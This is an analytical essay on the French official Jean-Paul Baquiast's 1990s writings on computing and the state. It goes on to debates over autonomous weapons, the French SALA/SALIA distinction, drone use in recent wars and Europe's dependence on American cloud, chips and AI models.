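# Jean-Paul Baquiast on AI, military robotics and European technological sovereignty

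## Who Jean-Paul Baquiast is and what the writing consists of

Jean-Paul Baquiast is a French writer on technology and the state, associated with the online review *Automates Intelligents*. He came to the subject through his work in government. In 1971 he was a *chargé de mission* (roughly, a policy adviser) at the Délégation à l'informatique, the office in charge of French computing policy. By June 1998 he was a *contrôleur d'État*, an official who oversees the finances of public bodies. That month, his *Rapport sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication* advised Émile Zuccarelli, the minister for the civil service, on how the internet would affect French administration. Both jobs put him close to the practical problem of what a state should do when it runs on machines and software it has to buy from elsewhere.

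The Délégation existed largely because of that problem. France had launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build its own computer industry, and civil servants with little background in computing had to bring the new machines, ideally French ones, into their ministries. Some of the ideas came from the armed forces. At a September 1971 meeting of a ministerial committee on computing, Baquiast handed out a defence journal article on modern supply management by Colonel Jean Guichard.

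### Sovereignty, dependence and dual use

A state or union has technological sovereignty if it can make, run and replace the technologies it relies on without another power's permission. A buyer is technologically dependent if it relies on a foreign supplier that it cannot replace quickly or affordably.

A country that imports all its office chairs and cannot make its own isn't dependent in any way that matters, because it could buy from someone else next month. An email system is harder to replace. Thousands of staff know how to use it, years of files are stored in its formats and other programs connect to it, so a ministry that switched would have to pay for retraining and conversion and cope with disruption. The supplier knows this and can charge more. The supplier's government may know it too, which matters a great deal if it can legally block a sale or an update.

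In 1998, Baquiast recommended that ministries consider free software (programs that anyone may run, study and modify) and simple network terminals in place of full personal computers. He expected this to save a lot of money and to turn officials into adult customers, able to hold their own against their suppliers. His argument about bargaining power seems right as far as it goes, because a ministry that can take its software to another contractor doesn't have to accept the first one's price. But free software doesn't change who makes the processors or the network equipment. Somebody also has to maintain the code, and a state may have every legal right to modify it without employing anyone who knows how.

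Dual-use technology, such as robotics, has both civilian and military uses. In *La robotique* (2015), an issue of Mag des ingénieurs de l'armement, a magazine by and for France's armament engineers, Bruno Sainjon traced robotics to the combination of machines and artificial intelligence through microcomputing. He wrote that people developed it to reach extreme environments and to exceed their own physical strength and capacity for handling information. He placed it in military and space technology, factories and daily life. An army that buys robots therefore draws on some of the same parts and skills as a carmaker, and a country that has let its civilian robotics industry disappear will probably come to depend on other countries for military robots too, without anyone having decided that it should.

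### Two texts from the 1990s

In *Les inforoutes et les administrations publiques*, Baquiast (1997) expected "information highways", then a common term for high-speed networks, to change the relations between administration, businesses and citizens. The seven-page article appeared in the *Revue française d'administration publique*, in an issue comparing France with Québec. His example was training policy, where he expected networks to change who informs and guides people looking for a course, who sets up the programmes and who teaches. But he thought the changes would show only in the parts of society already moving in that direction. He called his approach "systemic or organicist", which in ordinary usage means treating a society like a living body whose organs change together, rather than a machine with one operator.

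Baquiast wrote the 1998 report in response to the government's action programme to prepare France for the information society. Modernising public services was one of the programme's priorities. The report, in hypertext, combined his own analysis, proposals that ministers could act on soon, and a "bank of ideas" from individuals and companies. A student moderated an online forum for the project, and Anne Bedel, webmaster of the site Admiroutes, contributed her experience. Baquiast admitted that some of the company contributions were partly publicity, but kept them because they brought in some outside reality. He called his own analysis personal and probably too long.

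Baquiast's report is official advice from an insider with opinions, and a minister was free to ignore it. He is a good witness to what he saw. People he consulted told him, often while expressing enthusiasm, that his report would be hardly read and forgotten on publication, like all the others written about the internet in France over the previous three years. Central ministries had reasonable equipment, but local offices did not. Another report, on electronic commerce, had made its proposals in October 1997, and eight months later the government had still not taken the decisions needed to carry them out. Baquiast's forecasts are less well supported than his observations, because he offered them as judgements without calculations.

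Both texts are about administration. They show his thinking about technology and power in the late 1990s, but they cannot substitute for his later writing on AI or military robots. The 1998 report's table of contents has no heading on either subject.

### What he thought networks would do to the state

Baquiast organised the report around convergence, by which he meant that the old boundaries between technologies, organisations, cultures and timescales were disappearing. He expected telephone calls, data, sound and pictures to travel over the same networks throughout the developed world within three years, and in much of the poorer world within three to five. Hundreds of millions of people would be able to work together for about what they paid for television.

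He concluded from this that networks and the euro were turning each member state's administration into a regional one within a federal whole, and bringing about a United States of Europe. He saw no sense in assuming that the main administrative functions would stay national after 2000.

Baquiast's technical forecast was early but broadly right, while his political forecast failed. National governments in Europe still run their own tax offices, police forces and pension systems, and they do it over the kind of networks he described. A shared network makes joint administration cheaper, but it doesn't settle who pays for it or who has authority. Baquiast partly saw this difficulty, noting that no legal structure existed in which European administrations could even try working together on a sufficient scale. He seems to have assumed that the law would change to meet the need. This matters for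 any argument about European technology because it shows that a common technical interest can emerge mostly without a common political will.

Baquiast also addressed the worry that the nation state had no future. Critics on the left took "convergence" to be a free-market term, and Jack Lang, the former culture minister, had called it a Trojan horse that had entered Brussels. The Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty then being negotiated at the OECD, a group of rich market economies, gave them a specific reason for concern. The talks collapsed later that year. Baquiast thought that control over information and culture might pass from national governments, and from regional groupings such as the European Union, to large international companies. But he argued that no society could manage without public authority, as shown by countries where the state had stopped keeping order and redistributing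 some wealth. He thought the state had to change its form and should negotiate internationally for networks and content run as public services, on which citizens and big companies could work together.

The usual idea of sovereignty, not needing another power's permission, doesn't cover dependence on companies. A government could be entirely free of Washington and still be at the mercy of a company, including one in its own capital. In this passage, Baquiast worried about companies more than about foreign states. A policy of buying European would address only part of that worry.

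### The United States as competitor and as model

Baquiast wrote that globalisation seemed for the moment to benefit the United States greatly. He attributed American companies' success to logistics and the heavy spending on computing that good logistics requires, an explanation that echoes the colonel's article he had handed round in 1971. He said many French firms and government offices had not yet understood this and were hesitating to invest.

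He proposed largely copying American methods. French managers tended to leave the details of how work gets done to others, and he wanted them to attend to every step, as Americans did. American public bodies explained their methods on the web, so French ones only needed to study and adapt them. But he treated the United States as a rival in other respects. He wanted the education and culture ministries to open their collections to young people through multimedia, to counter the violence of American film and television. He also warned French companies that competitors were listening in on the networks and that some firms were naive about this.

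Still, Baquiast put most of the blame in the report on France. He said the country was behind because its decision-makers had refused to spend the money or to adopt the methods that would have earned it back. He estimated that France needed to spend one to three billion francs a year (about 150 to 460 million euros) over two or three budgets, not counting schools. He wanted each ministry to buy equipment for projects its own services had worked out, rather than have a central office hand out identical machines. He associated that centralized approach with the mistakes of the Plan informatique pour tous, a 1980s scheme to put computers into schools. In these passages he seems more exasperated with how the French state managed its spending than protectionist, and nothing he proposed required France to keep out American technology.

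### Whether people or technologies are in charge

In the report, Baquiast described the internet as a tidal wave of communication that was bound to change things, people and the relations between them. He told readers to persuade themselves that every problem has an internet solution that only remains to be found. Taken literally, this leaves people little to decide. Yet he also attributed France's delay to the choices of particular people, and much of his advice is about making them choose differently. Ministers, he advised, had to give the orders, check that staff carried them out and use the tools themselves. A director who would not use email could slow down a whole office.

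One can reconcile these by supposing that the technology determines what is possible and makes delay harmful, while people still decide how to use it and who gains. Baquiast wrote something close to this about power. He rejected the view that power will always be power, with or without the internet, and argued that putting budgets, purchases and subsidies online would change the balance between officials and citizens, though conflicts and abuses would continue in other forms. This is a claim about what a deliberate policy of openness could do, so it would be odd to call it determinism.

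But the reconciliation requires him to give up the slogan. Unemployment, which he discussed at some length, is an example. He proposed giving jobless people access to the professional internet, almost free at first, on the same terms as connected citizens and firms. That would help somebody find a vacancy or learn a skill, but it would not create vacancies. He conceded elsewhere that globalisation and the information society could themselves leave more people unemployed and excluded from society.

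Office networks raise the same difficulty. Baquiast wanted them to weaken hierarchy, with the centre encouraging initiatives from local staff instead of deciding for them. He also recognised that staff might see the new methods as a way to watch them. An email system that lets a clerk in Marseille ask a colleague in Lille a question also lets a manager count how many messages each of them answers. The difference between the two uses has to come from rules about who may look at what. His remedy was for the users themselves to evaluate the tools continuously, with staff representatives involved from the start. This proposal is modest, and it is a better guide to who controls a technology than the image of the tidal wave.

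Baquiast left cryptology, security and infrastructure to other government working groups and promised only passing references to them. Questions of technological sovereignty depend largely on those subjects, so the report says less about them than a reader interested in defence would want. It does mention the armed forces in a passage on organised crime. Citing *Les seigneurs du crime* (1998), by the Swiss sociologist Jean Ziegler, Baquiast argued that only national administrations acting together could defeat mafias able to combine violence with global finance. He added that police and defence forces would need adequate means of investigation on the networks and were far from having them. He wrote that the danger looked marginal to a citizen of a country like France but was very great.

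## Autonomous military systems and human control

Baquiast's 1998 report mentioned defence only in passing, and his later views on military robots are hard to establish. The best clue is a bibliography entry in Lefèvre (2008), *La robotisation des armées occidentales modernes*, a dissertation from the institute of political studies in Strasbourg. The entry is for "Le projet SWARMS", a 2005 article on the *Automates Intelligents* website signed only "JPB". The initials and the website fit Baquiast, but they don't prove he wrote it. SWARMS stood for Scalable sWarms of Autonomous Robots and Mobile Sensors, and Lefèvre listed the article under ground robots. The bibliography also includes a 2005 article by Alain De Neve on European drones, published on Admiroutes, whose webmaster had helped Baquiast in 1998.

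So people close to Baquiast were probably following military robotics by 2005. But a title and some initials don't show what he predicted, whom he would have blamed for a robot's mistakes, or whether he wanted military robots banned, limited or built in Europe. The arguments have to come from other people, and it would be wrong to attribute them to him.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

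With remote control, a person watches through the machine's sensors and decides what it does. An automatic machine reacts to a set trigger in a set way, as a thermostat does. An autonomous machine has a goal and works out how to reach it in circumstances its makers did not individually specify. There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy, and one machine can combine all three kinds of control. A drone might hold its height automatically, find its own way to a valley and then wait for a person to give the order to fire.

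The most important question about autonomy in weapons is who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many autonomous military robots do not meet this definition. Atherton (2020) reported in *DARPA wants commanding robots to work like a video game* that in December 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had hundreds of robots scout a fake city in Mississippi. A small group of infantry directed the robots, which worked together to show the soldiers more of the city than a human team could have seen.

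French officials distinguish between a SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*), a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and a SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*), a lethal weapon with some autonomous functions. The defence ministry's ethics committee set out the difference in 2021. It reserved "SALA" for weapons able to change their own rules of engagement beyond the limits their commanders had set, and it advised France to renounce them while leaving room for SALIA. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), defence committee chair Françoise Dumas opened an earlier hearing on SALA by saying that "killer robots" aroused many fears and fantasies.

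### A piloted drone, a missile-defence gun and a lost radio link

Hezbollah has attacked Israeli positions in southern Lebanon with explosive drones that pilots steer through an optical fibre, according to FMES (2026), a French strategic studies institute. Because a person picks the target and flies the drone into it, the drone is a remote-controlled weapon, neither SALA nor SALIA, however sophisticated its electronics.

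The radar of a ship's missile-defence gun detects objects that are fast enough and heading towards the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires at them without human approval. It therefore counts as an autonomous weapon system, even though its rules are simple and most people would call it automatic. In French terminology it is a SALIA. General Bouquin, writing on the military affairs site Theatrum Belli, thought that soldiers had generally chosen well what to automate, and gave air defence as a case where reaction times are too short for normal decision-making.

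The third case is a drone that loses its radio link. If the pilot has already marked a tank and the drone keeps following it, a person has chosen the target and the drone completes the task. If the link drops before the pilot has found anything and the drone searches the area for something that looks like a tank, it selects its own target and is therefore an autonomous weapon system. It is still a SALIA if its commanders fixed the area and the kind of target in advance. The same model of drone could behave either way, depending on its software.

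Neither definition gives lawmakers quite what they need. The broad one groups the searching drone, which worries many people, with the ship's gun, which hardly anyone wants to ban. The French position allows both and forbids a weapon that rewrites its own orders, which few commanders would want anyway, so France gives up very little by renouncing it. People also use the terms loosely. EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre*, written by students at a French business school, lists SALA among the things now leaving science fiction. That is fair if the term means autonomous weapons in general, but much less so under the ethics committee's definition. It would be more useful to ask whether the weapon attacks missiles or people, how large an area it searches and for how long.

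### Arguments for letting the machine choose

The French army (armée de Terre, 2022) considered an attack by a very large number of networked machines that move fast, exchange data constantly and act in several places at once. It argued that countering such an attack far exceeds what people can perceive and think through. If a defence that waits for people will lose, machines have to make at least some of the decisions to fire.

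This seems right about incoming missiles and drones, but it doesn't show that a machine should pick out people in a town, where targets move at walking pace and the hard part is knowing who they are. A supporter could reply that drones have crews, and that a defence that can't hit the crews will keep shooting down drones until it runs out of ammunition. That's true, but crews don't move at the speed of a missile, so there will often be time to ask a person.

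Jamming is a better argument for the searching drone, because the enemy can jam a piloted drone's radio link, and a drone that can carry on alone is still of some use when that happens. Hezbollah's fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect, weakens this argument mainly at short range. A cable limits how far a drone can go and can snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot. At longer range, the version that follows a target already chosen by a pilot would meet part of the need, though it can't help a pilot who loses the link on the way.

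Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 combined these methods. According to FMES, 117 drones launched from trucks hit five airfields and destroyed dozens of aircraft. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the operation had used a corresponding number of operators. Ukraine's security service later said that some drones had lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. This was among the least troubling uses of autonomy in a weapon because the targets were military aircraft parked on known airfields, and using the same software over a city street would raise much harder questions.

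An article on Theatrum Belli argued against restraint on the grounds that Russia, Israel, China and various armed groups are investing in robots whatever ethicists think, so a country that holds back will end up weaker than its enemies. This assumes that the best answer to an autonomous weapon is another one, but sometimes it will be a jammer, a net or a cheap gun. Countries have also agreed to limit weapons that their rivals could build, such as chemical weapons. Supporters of an arms build-up can fairly reply that inspectors can look for a chemical plant, whereas a software update could turn a piloted drone into one that searches for its own targets overnight. Inspecting the hardware wouldn't settle the matter either, since many of the parts are civilian. The Académie des technologies (2015) wrote of "so-called" military technologies when it discussed drones. This difficulty with inspection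 is the strongest part of the argument from competition. It gives reason to expect cheating, but a rule that some countries break can still restrain the others.

### Arguments for keeping a person in charge

In a well-known argument from 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow held that fighting justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon chose the target, neither the programmer nor the officer did, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody is answerable, so using such a weapon is wrong.

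Sparrow's argument is weakest on the officer who launches the drone. An artillery commander doesn't see each person a shell will hit but is still responsible for deciding to fire at that place, and the same arguably applies to a drone. Sparrow's defenders can answer that a gunner knows roughly where the shell will land, while someone who releases a drone to search a wide area for six hours may have no idea what it will find. Both sides have a point, and together they suggest limits on area, time and type of target more than a ban on every weapon that fires by itself. With tight limits, the officer can foresee the result well enough to answer for it.

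Lefèvre also worried that robots would make war seem ordinary. Voters dislike seeing their own soldiers killed, and this restrains governments. If robots replace soldiers, that restraint weakens and governments fight more often. But Lefèvre also reasonably listed saving lives among the reasons to build robots, and taking soldiers out of danger both saves lives and weakens the restraint. Nobody would keep soldiers in danger just to discourage governments from fighting. A parliament could require a vote before the government sends robots abroad, as it might for troops, but a vote would not replace the public's fear of casualties. Keeping a human pilot would not help either, because the argument applies as much to remote-controlled drones as to autonomous ones.

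### Forecasts and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Forecasts about military robots have a mixed record. Lefèvre described Future Combat Systems, an American programme that included ground robots and reconnaissance drones. It was meant to make up most of the country's forces by 2015–2020, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009. According to the Theatrum Belli article on competition, written some years later, after Russia had sent robots to Syria, countries were still struggling to field fully operational robots, apart from reconnaissance and mine-clearing machines such as the PackBot and the Talon.

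Ukraine changed this, mostly with cheap drones. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, compared their spread to the motorisation of armies in the last century and described drones as consumable objects that armies keep adapting. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that robotic systems alone had won a fight for the first time. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), three French senators, cited the announcement in a report warning that France was not ready for a war of robots. "Alone" means that no soldiers fought beside the machines, but people could still have operated them remotely and chosen the targets. According to FMES, most ground robots still do support work, such as carrying equipment and evacuating the wounded.

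Kallenborn (2021) reported that Israel used a true drone swarm in combat in Gaza in May 2021, which he called a world first. A small number of drones coordinated their searches, and he didn't think the technology was especially sophisticated. Software that recommends targets may have mattered more in the later war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked every target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, people approved each attack but had very little control. Definitions of autonomous weapons don't cover this, because a person gives the final approval. The French defence ministry's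 Task Force IA (2019) had already complained that killer robots were monopolising ethical thinking about military AI.

In 2026, during the war with Iran, an unmanned American boat, the Corsair, struck the Bandar Abbas naval base, where a midget submarine hung out of the water under a gantry. Theatrum Belli's *Les drones dans le monde maritime* described this as officially the first American strike with an attack boat of this kind. The Corsair is 7.3 metres long and can reportedly carry 450 kilograms for 1,000 nautical miles. A long-range boat without a crew changes what a navy can risk, but one sent against a stationary target doesn't need to decide what to attack.

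These cases support a forecast that armies would use large numbers of unmanned machines. They are much weaker evidence that machines now commonly choose whom to kill. Ifri nonetheless warned in September 2026 that people risk rapidly losing control over entire aspects of military operations. France's Pendragon project may be the next test. The French army is due to receive its first robotic combat unit from summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones, according to *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026). The machines are supposed to carry out missions in total autonomy, which to an ordinary reader sounds like what France's ethics committee wanted to renounce. The army can say that the robots are SALIA because commanders will still set the mission and its limits, but human control would then depend heavily on how tight those limits are.

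### Who sets the limits

Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

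Suppliers can also try to limit how armies use their software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Armies that buy software they can't replace share the Pentagon's worry, including European armies that depend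 on American suppliers. But Anthropic wanted to use its position to keep people in charge of weapons, and a government with full control of its own software would not have faced such objections from a supplier.

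## American dominance, surveillance and the case for European capacity

In 1998 Baquiast called the internet the busiest field for industrial and commercial espionage. He warned French companies about "Grandes Oreilles" (Big Ears) but didn't say whose they were. French readers probably thought of the Americans, because a study for the European Parliament had just drawn attention to Echelon, an interception network the United States ran with its English-speaking allies. Baquiast thought the subject deserved its own report.

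His advice on the state's own computing has more to do with sovereignty. He opposed handing whole computing departments to private contractors, as Britain had done, and warned that the French government's computing was in danger. Its engineers had poor career prospects, and unexpected freezes or cuts sometimes took 30% of a computing budget mid-year. He wanted protected, multi-year budgets. Departments that bought through an outside purchasing body would still need people who understood what they were buying, but many had chosen to give up that expertise. Following this advice would make it easier for the state to change suppliers. However, he also wanted ministries to build their big applications around off-the-shelf software, which saves money but ties the state more closely to its vendors.

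Baquiast proposed small joint projects between national administrations in Europe. He complained that subsidiarity, the EU principle of leaving to national governments what they can do well enough themselves, had become an excuse for not working together. His proposal was far from a plan to build a European computer industry, an idea that belonged more to Maurice Allègre, who headed the Délégation à l'informatique when Baquiast worked there. In European Scientist's *Il y a des leçons à tirer du Plan Calcul*, Allègre recalled the reasoning behind the plan, which was that France and Europe had to be good at computing because it was new and very important for the future.

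Baquiast's 1997 and 1998 texts are too close together to show much change in his views. The great power he discussed in 1998 was the United States, and neither China nor Russia appears in the report's headings.

### The argument and where its steps come from

The case that people now make for European capacity goes well beyond what Baquiast wrote in the 1990s. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI gives power to those who have it. (Supplied. Baquiast said something similar about computing and logistics.)
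2. The United States controls the main things needed to make and run AI. (Supplied.)
3. Dependence exposes Europe to pressure and surveillance. (Partly Baquiast's. He warned about eavesdropping and about weak buyers, but the idea of a foreign government cutting off a service is an addition.)
4. Rules and careful purchasing cannot remove that exposure. (Supplied, and it sits badly with his faith in better purchasing.)
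5. Europe can afford to build its own. (Supplied. His one to three billion francs a year was for equipping and training French officials.)
6. So Europe should build its own. (Supplied.)

Even if the first five steps are true, the sixth doesn't follow. Europe would also need to know that what it built would remove the exposure, and that the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

The first step is true but easy to exaggerate. Papaemmanuel and Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) argue that military advantage now depends on collecting and combining data, computing power and rapid innovation, as well as on designing good aircraft and tanks. They write that sovereignty shows less in laws than in lines of code. But they also report that Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025 for more than $2.6 billion, or about $580 each. A country with excellent software but no factories would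 do badly in that kind of war.

### What the United States controls

American control is clearest in cloud computing, where customers rent storage and processing from a provider's data centres. According to Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 69% of the European market. The figure seems to come from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, which published it in 2021 and put the share at 70% in 2025. Synergy also found that European providers' share of the market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there.

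Europeans had good reason to worry about American surveillance in those years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had revealed the agency's large-scale spying. Nearly eight years later, Nocetti (2021) described new calls from EU leaders for "digital sovereignty" and a continuing dispute over whether Europe was a "digital colony". Customers had meanwhile kept buying American products, so fear of surveillance evidently wasn't enough to make them switch.

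Europe's position in chips is more mixed. Confrontations Europe puts Europe's share of world production at 8%, but this figure covers chips of every kind, so it is a poor measure of Europe's position in AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. No single country controls this supply chain. Europe holds one vital part of it, though American pressure has helped persuade the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20% of the world market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors pointed out in 2025 that the Commission itself was forecasting 11.7%.

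Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. These figures are rough because the database covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are still American, while the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are Chinese. This evidence supports the second step of the argument fairly well, but for a European who wants to leave an American supplier, the best replacement may be Chinese.

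### A ministry with an American model

Suppose a European labour ministry uses an American model to summarise case files and draft letters. An American cloud company runs the model in a data centre near Frankfurt, and the files never leave Germany.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Storing data in Europe therefore makes little difference if the provider can still access it. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering a case in which Microsoft had refused to give prosecutors emails that it kept in Ireland.

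An American prosecutor who wants the content of the ministry's files has to convince a judge that they probably contain evidence of a crime. The judge then issues a warrant to the cloud company, and can forbid it to tell the ministry. The company can object, but the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have an agreement with Washington under it, such as Britain. The EU opened talks on an agreement in 2019. Until one is in force, the company has to rely on a vaguer principle that courts should show some respect for other countries' laws. Complying with the warrant may also break the EU's data protection law, which restricts the transfer of personal data on the strength of a foreign court order alone. The company decides which law to risk breaking, without the ministry's involvement.

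This power covers evidence in particular cases, not mass surveillance. The spying that Snowden revealed rested partly on another law, a 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Watching America's *Pressure on Google for PRISM* (2013) explained that this law gave Europeans even less protection than Americans, and that American firms operating in Europe could be legally compelled to surrender Europeans' data. Tréguer (2018), in *US Technology Companies and State Surveillance in the Post-Snowden Context*, placed the companies between cooperation and resistance. Microsoft resisted in its Irish case, but a ministry can't count on such resistance. In June 2025 Microsoft France's director of legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added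 that this had never happened.

Encryption helps with stored files if only the ministry has the key. It helps much less while the model is processing text, because the text ordinarily has to be unencrypted. The ministry should therefore ask what data the company records and how soon it deletes them, since the company can't hand over data it no longer has.

The ministry could have European ownership, European jurisdiction or the ability to switch supplier without having the other two, though people often treat them as one thing. It could move to a company like Bleu, which belongs to the French firms Orange and Capgemini and offers Microsoft's services from data centres in France. American courts would then find it much harder to get the files, but Microsoft would still write the software, and Washington could forbid it to supply updates. Or the ministry could stay with its American provider,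 keep its own copies in open formats and regularly test a second model. A cut-off might then disrupt its work for only a few weeks, but American authorities could still use a warrant to get the files as easily as before.

The ministry would be best protected if its own staff ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody in the United States would hold the files or be able to switch the model off, even if an American company had developed it. The chips would probably be American too, but those already installed would keep working. The model would be weaker in many cases, and the ministry would need the kind of engineers whom Baquiast said the state was failing to keep. Jean-Paul Smets, in the title of his article in Annales des Mines' *La souveraineté numérique* (2023), says that one has to choose between digital trust and autonomy. That is a bit stark for a ministry with many systems,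 which could choose autonomy for the sensitive ones and accept dependence for the rest.

The third step is sound as far as it concerns pressure, because the danger of a cut-off is no longer hypothetical. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Gélis, Chaker and Colas (2026), in *La « souveraineté augmentée », nouvelle grammaire de la puissance*, define sovereignty as the ability to keep one's freedom to act and think, and argue that the old view of it worked only while nobody was openly using interdependence as a weapon.

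The case for European capacity needs a qualification on surveillance. CEPS (2013), a Brussels think tank, studied mass surveillance by EU member states themselves for the European Parliament, including whether it was compatible with EU law. Moving the ministry's files to a European company would make them harder for Washington to obtain but might make them easier for a European intelligence service to obtain. A ministry may be happy with that exchange, but a citizen whose own government is watching her has less reason to be.

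### Whether rules would be cheaper

Passing a law costs the EU very little compared with the billions needed to build data centres, and foreign companies pay to comply. Bradford (2026), a law professor known for her work on how EU rules spread abroad, argues that states can still regulate technology companies and that Europe has leverage of its own. Companies want access to its large market, and often find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere than to make separate products.

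The EU's Data Act addresses dependence directly by requiring cloud providers to make switching easier and banning switching charges from January 2027. This may well help an ordinary ministry more than a new chip factory would.

But a right to leave is of little use without an alternative to move to. Confrontations Europe lists the EU's digital laws and concludes that Europe has good rules while China and the United States have Big Tech. Its example is Gaia-X, a European cloud project launched in 2020, which brought in Amazon, Microsoft and Google along with China's Alibaba and Huawei. A European law also can't cancel an American warrant; it can only make obeying the warrant more expensive. And a government that could not work for a week without an American company will hesitate to fine it, particularly when the United States threatens tariffs in response to European digital rules, as it did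 in August 2025. The fourth step is therefore too strong as it stands, because rules can remove part of the exposure, but Europe would enforce its rules more confidently if it had some alternatives of its own.

### Whether the gap is too wide

Le Picard (2026) points out that four of the world's twenty most valuable listed companies were European in 2000, and none in 2025. He adds that AI now requires colossal investment in physical infrastructure. In a 2026 report, the French Sénat also describes an "asymmetry" in AI investment. In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning to invest about $650 billion in total that year. The EU's InvestAI initiative, announced a year earlier, aimed to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres.

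Supporters of building sometimes cite a much larger figure, as SKEMA Publika (2025), the think tank of a French business school, does with the estimate by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, that Europe needs €750 to 800 billion of investment a year. That estimate is for reviving the European economy in general, so it is not the price of sovereignty in AI. Still, €20 billion is only about 0.1% of the EU's annual output, and Europe could afford several times more. It has more trouble agreeing on who pays and where the data centres go, and finding enough electricity for them.

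France has tried to build European capacity before. In the early 1970s its computer maker CII joined Germany's Siemens and the Dutch firm Philips in an alliance, Unidata, to compete with IBM. Unidata had money and engineers, but it collapsed in 1975 when the French government changed its mind and chose to merge CII with a company linked to the American firm Honeywell. Baquiast's forecast that networks would bring about a United States of Europe failed for a similar reason.

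In June 2026 the European Commission presented a "technological sovereignty package". Buhler (2026) argues in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that it bluntly showed how far Europe depends on the United States. In his view, this dependence had long been painless, and Europeans had accepted it much as they had accepted relying on American weapons. He stresses that American companies dominate the chips, data storage and processing, and computing power on which AI relies. The Commission had already said in April 2025 that it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling capacity would reduce this dependence only if somebody other than the three American companies ran a good part of it. A data centre in Spain full of Amazon's servers would create some jobs but leave the labour ministry as dependent as before.

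Europe could pursue a cheaper aim than matching the Americans. Le Picard (2025) suggests that Europe's main asset may be specialised AI for particular industries, which fits the trend towards smaller models. A ministry that summarises case files only needs a model that is good enough, that its own people can run, and that nobody abroad can withdraw. The gap with the United States is a very strong objection to a plan to overtake it at the frontier, but a rather weak one to a plan for a usable fallback. The fallback would do less for the armed forces, though, since an army, unlike a labour ministry, may lose to an opponent with a slightly better system.

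### Whether European military AI would feed an arms race

Expanding European capacity for the armed forces also means building more weapons. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, gave the conclusion of its report on military AI a heading about perpetuating war through new technologies. One chapter traces how military "innovation" spreads from country to country. This spread is a particular problem for Europe because its governments buy weapons in small numbers, so manufacturers need exports to cover their costs. A drone developed to free France from American suppliers may therefore be used in a war that doesn't involve France.

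A lot of European military AI has uses other than choosing targets. CMS, a law firm, describes European projects that include cyber defence agents, software for analysing satellite images and robots for battlefield deliveries. But another project is developing a swarm of ten drones, and a swarm that searches well would also be useful for attack.

Supporters can also say that Europe would be replacing American systems with its own, so the total number of weapons needn't rise. That's plausible for software Europe already buys, but much less so for new robotic units, which Russia would see as an addition however Europe described them. Independence would also let European governments set stricter or looser limits on their weapons than Washington does. The arms race objection therefore gives little reason to keep the labour ministry on an American cloud, but it is a good reason for parliaments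 to settle the limits on autonomous weapons before paying for European ones.
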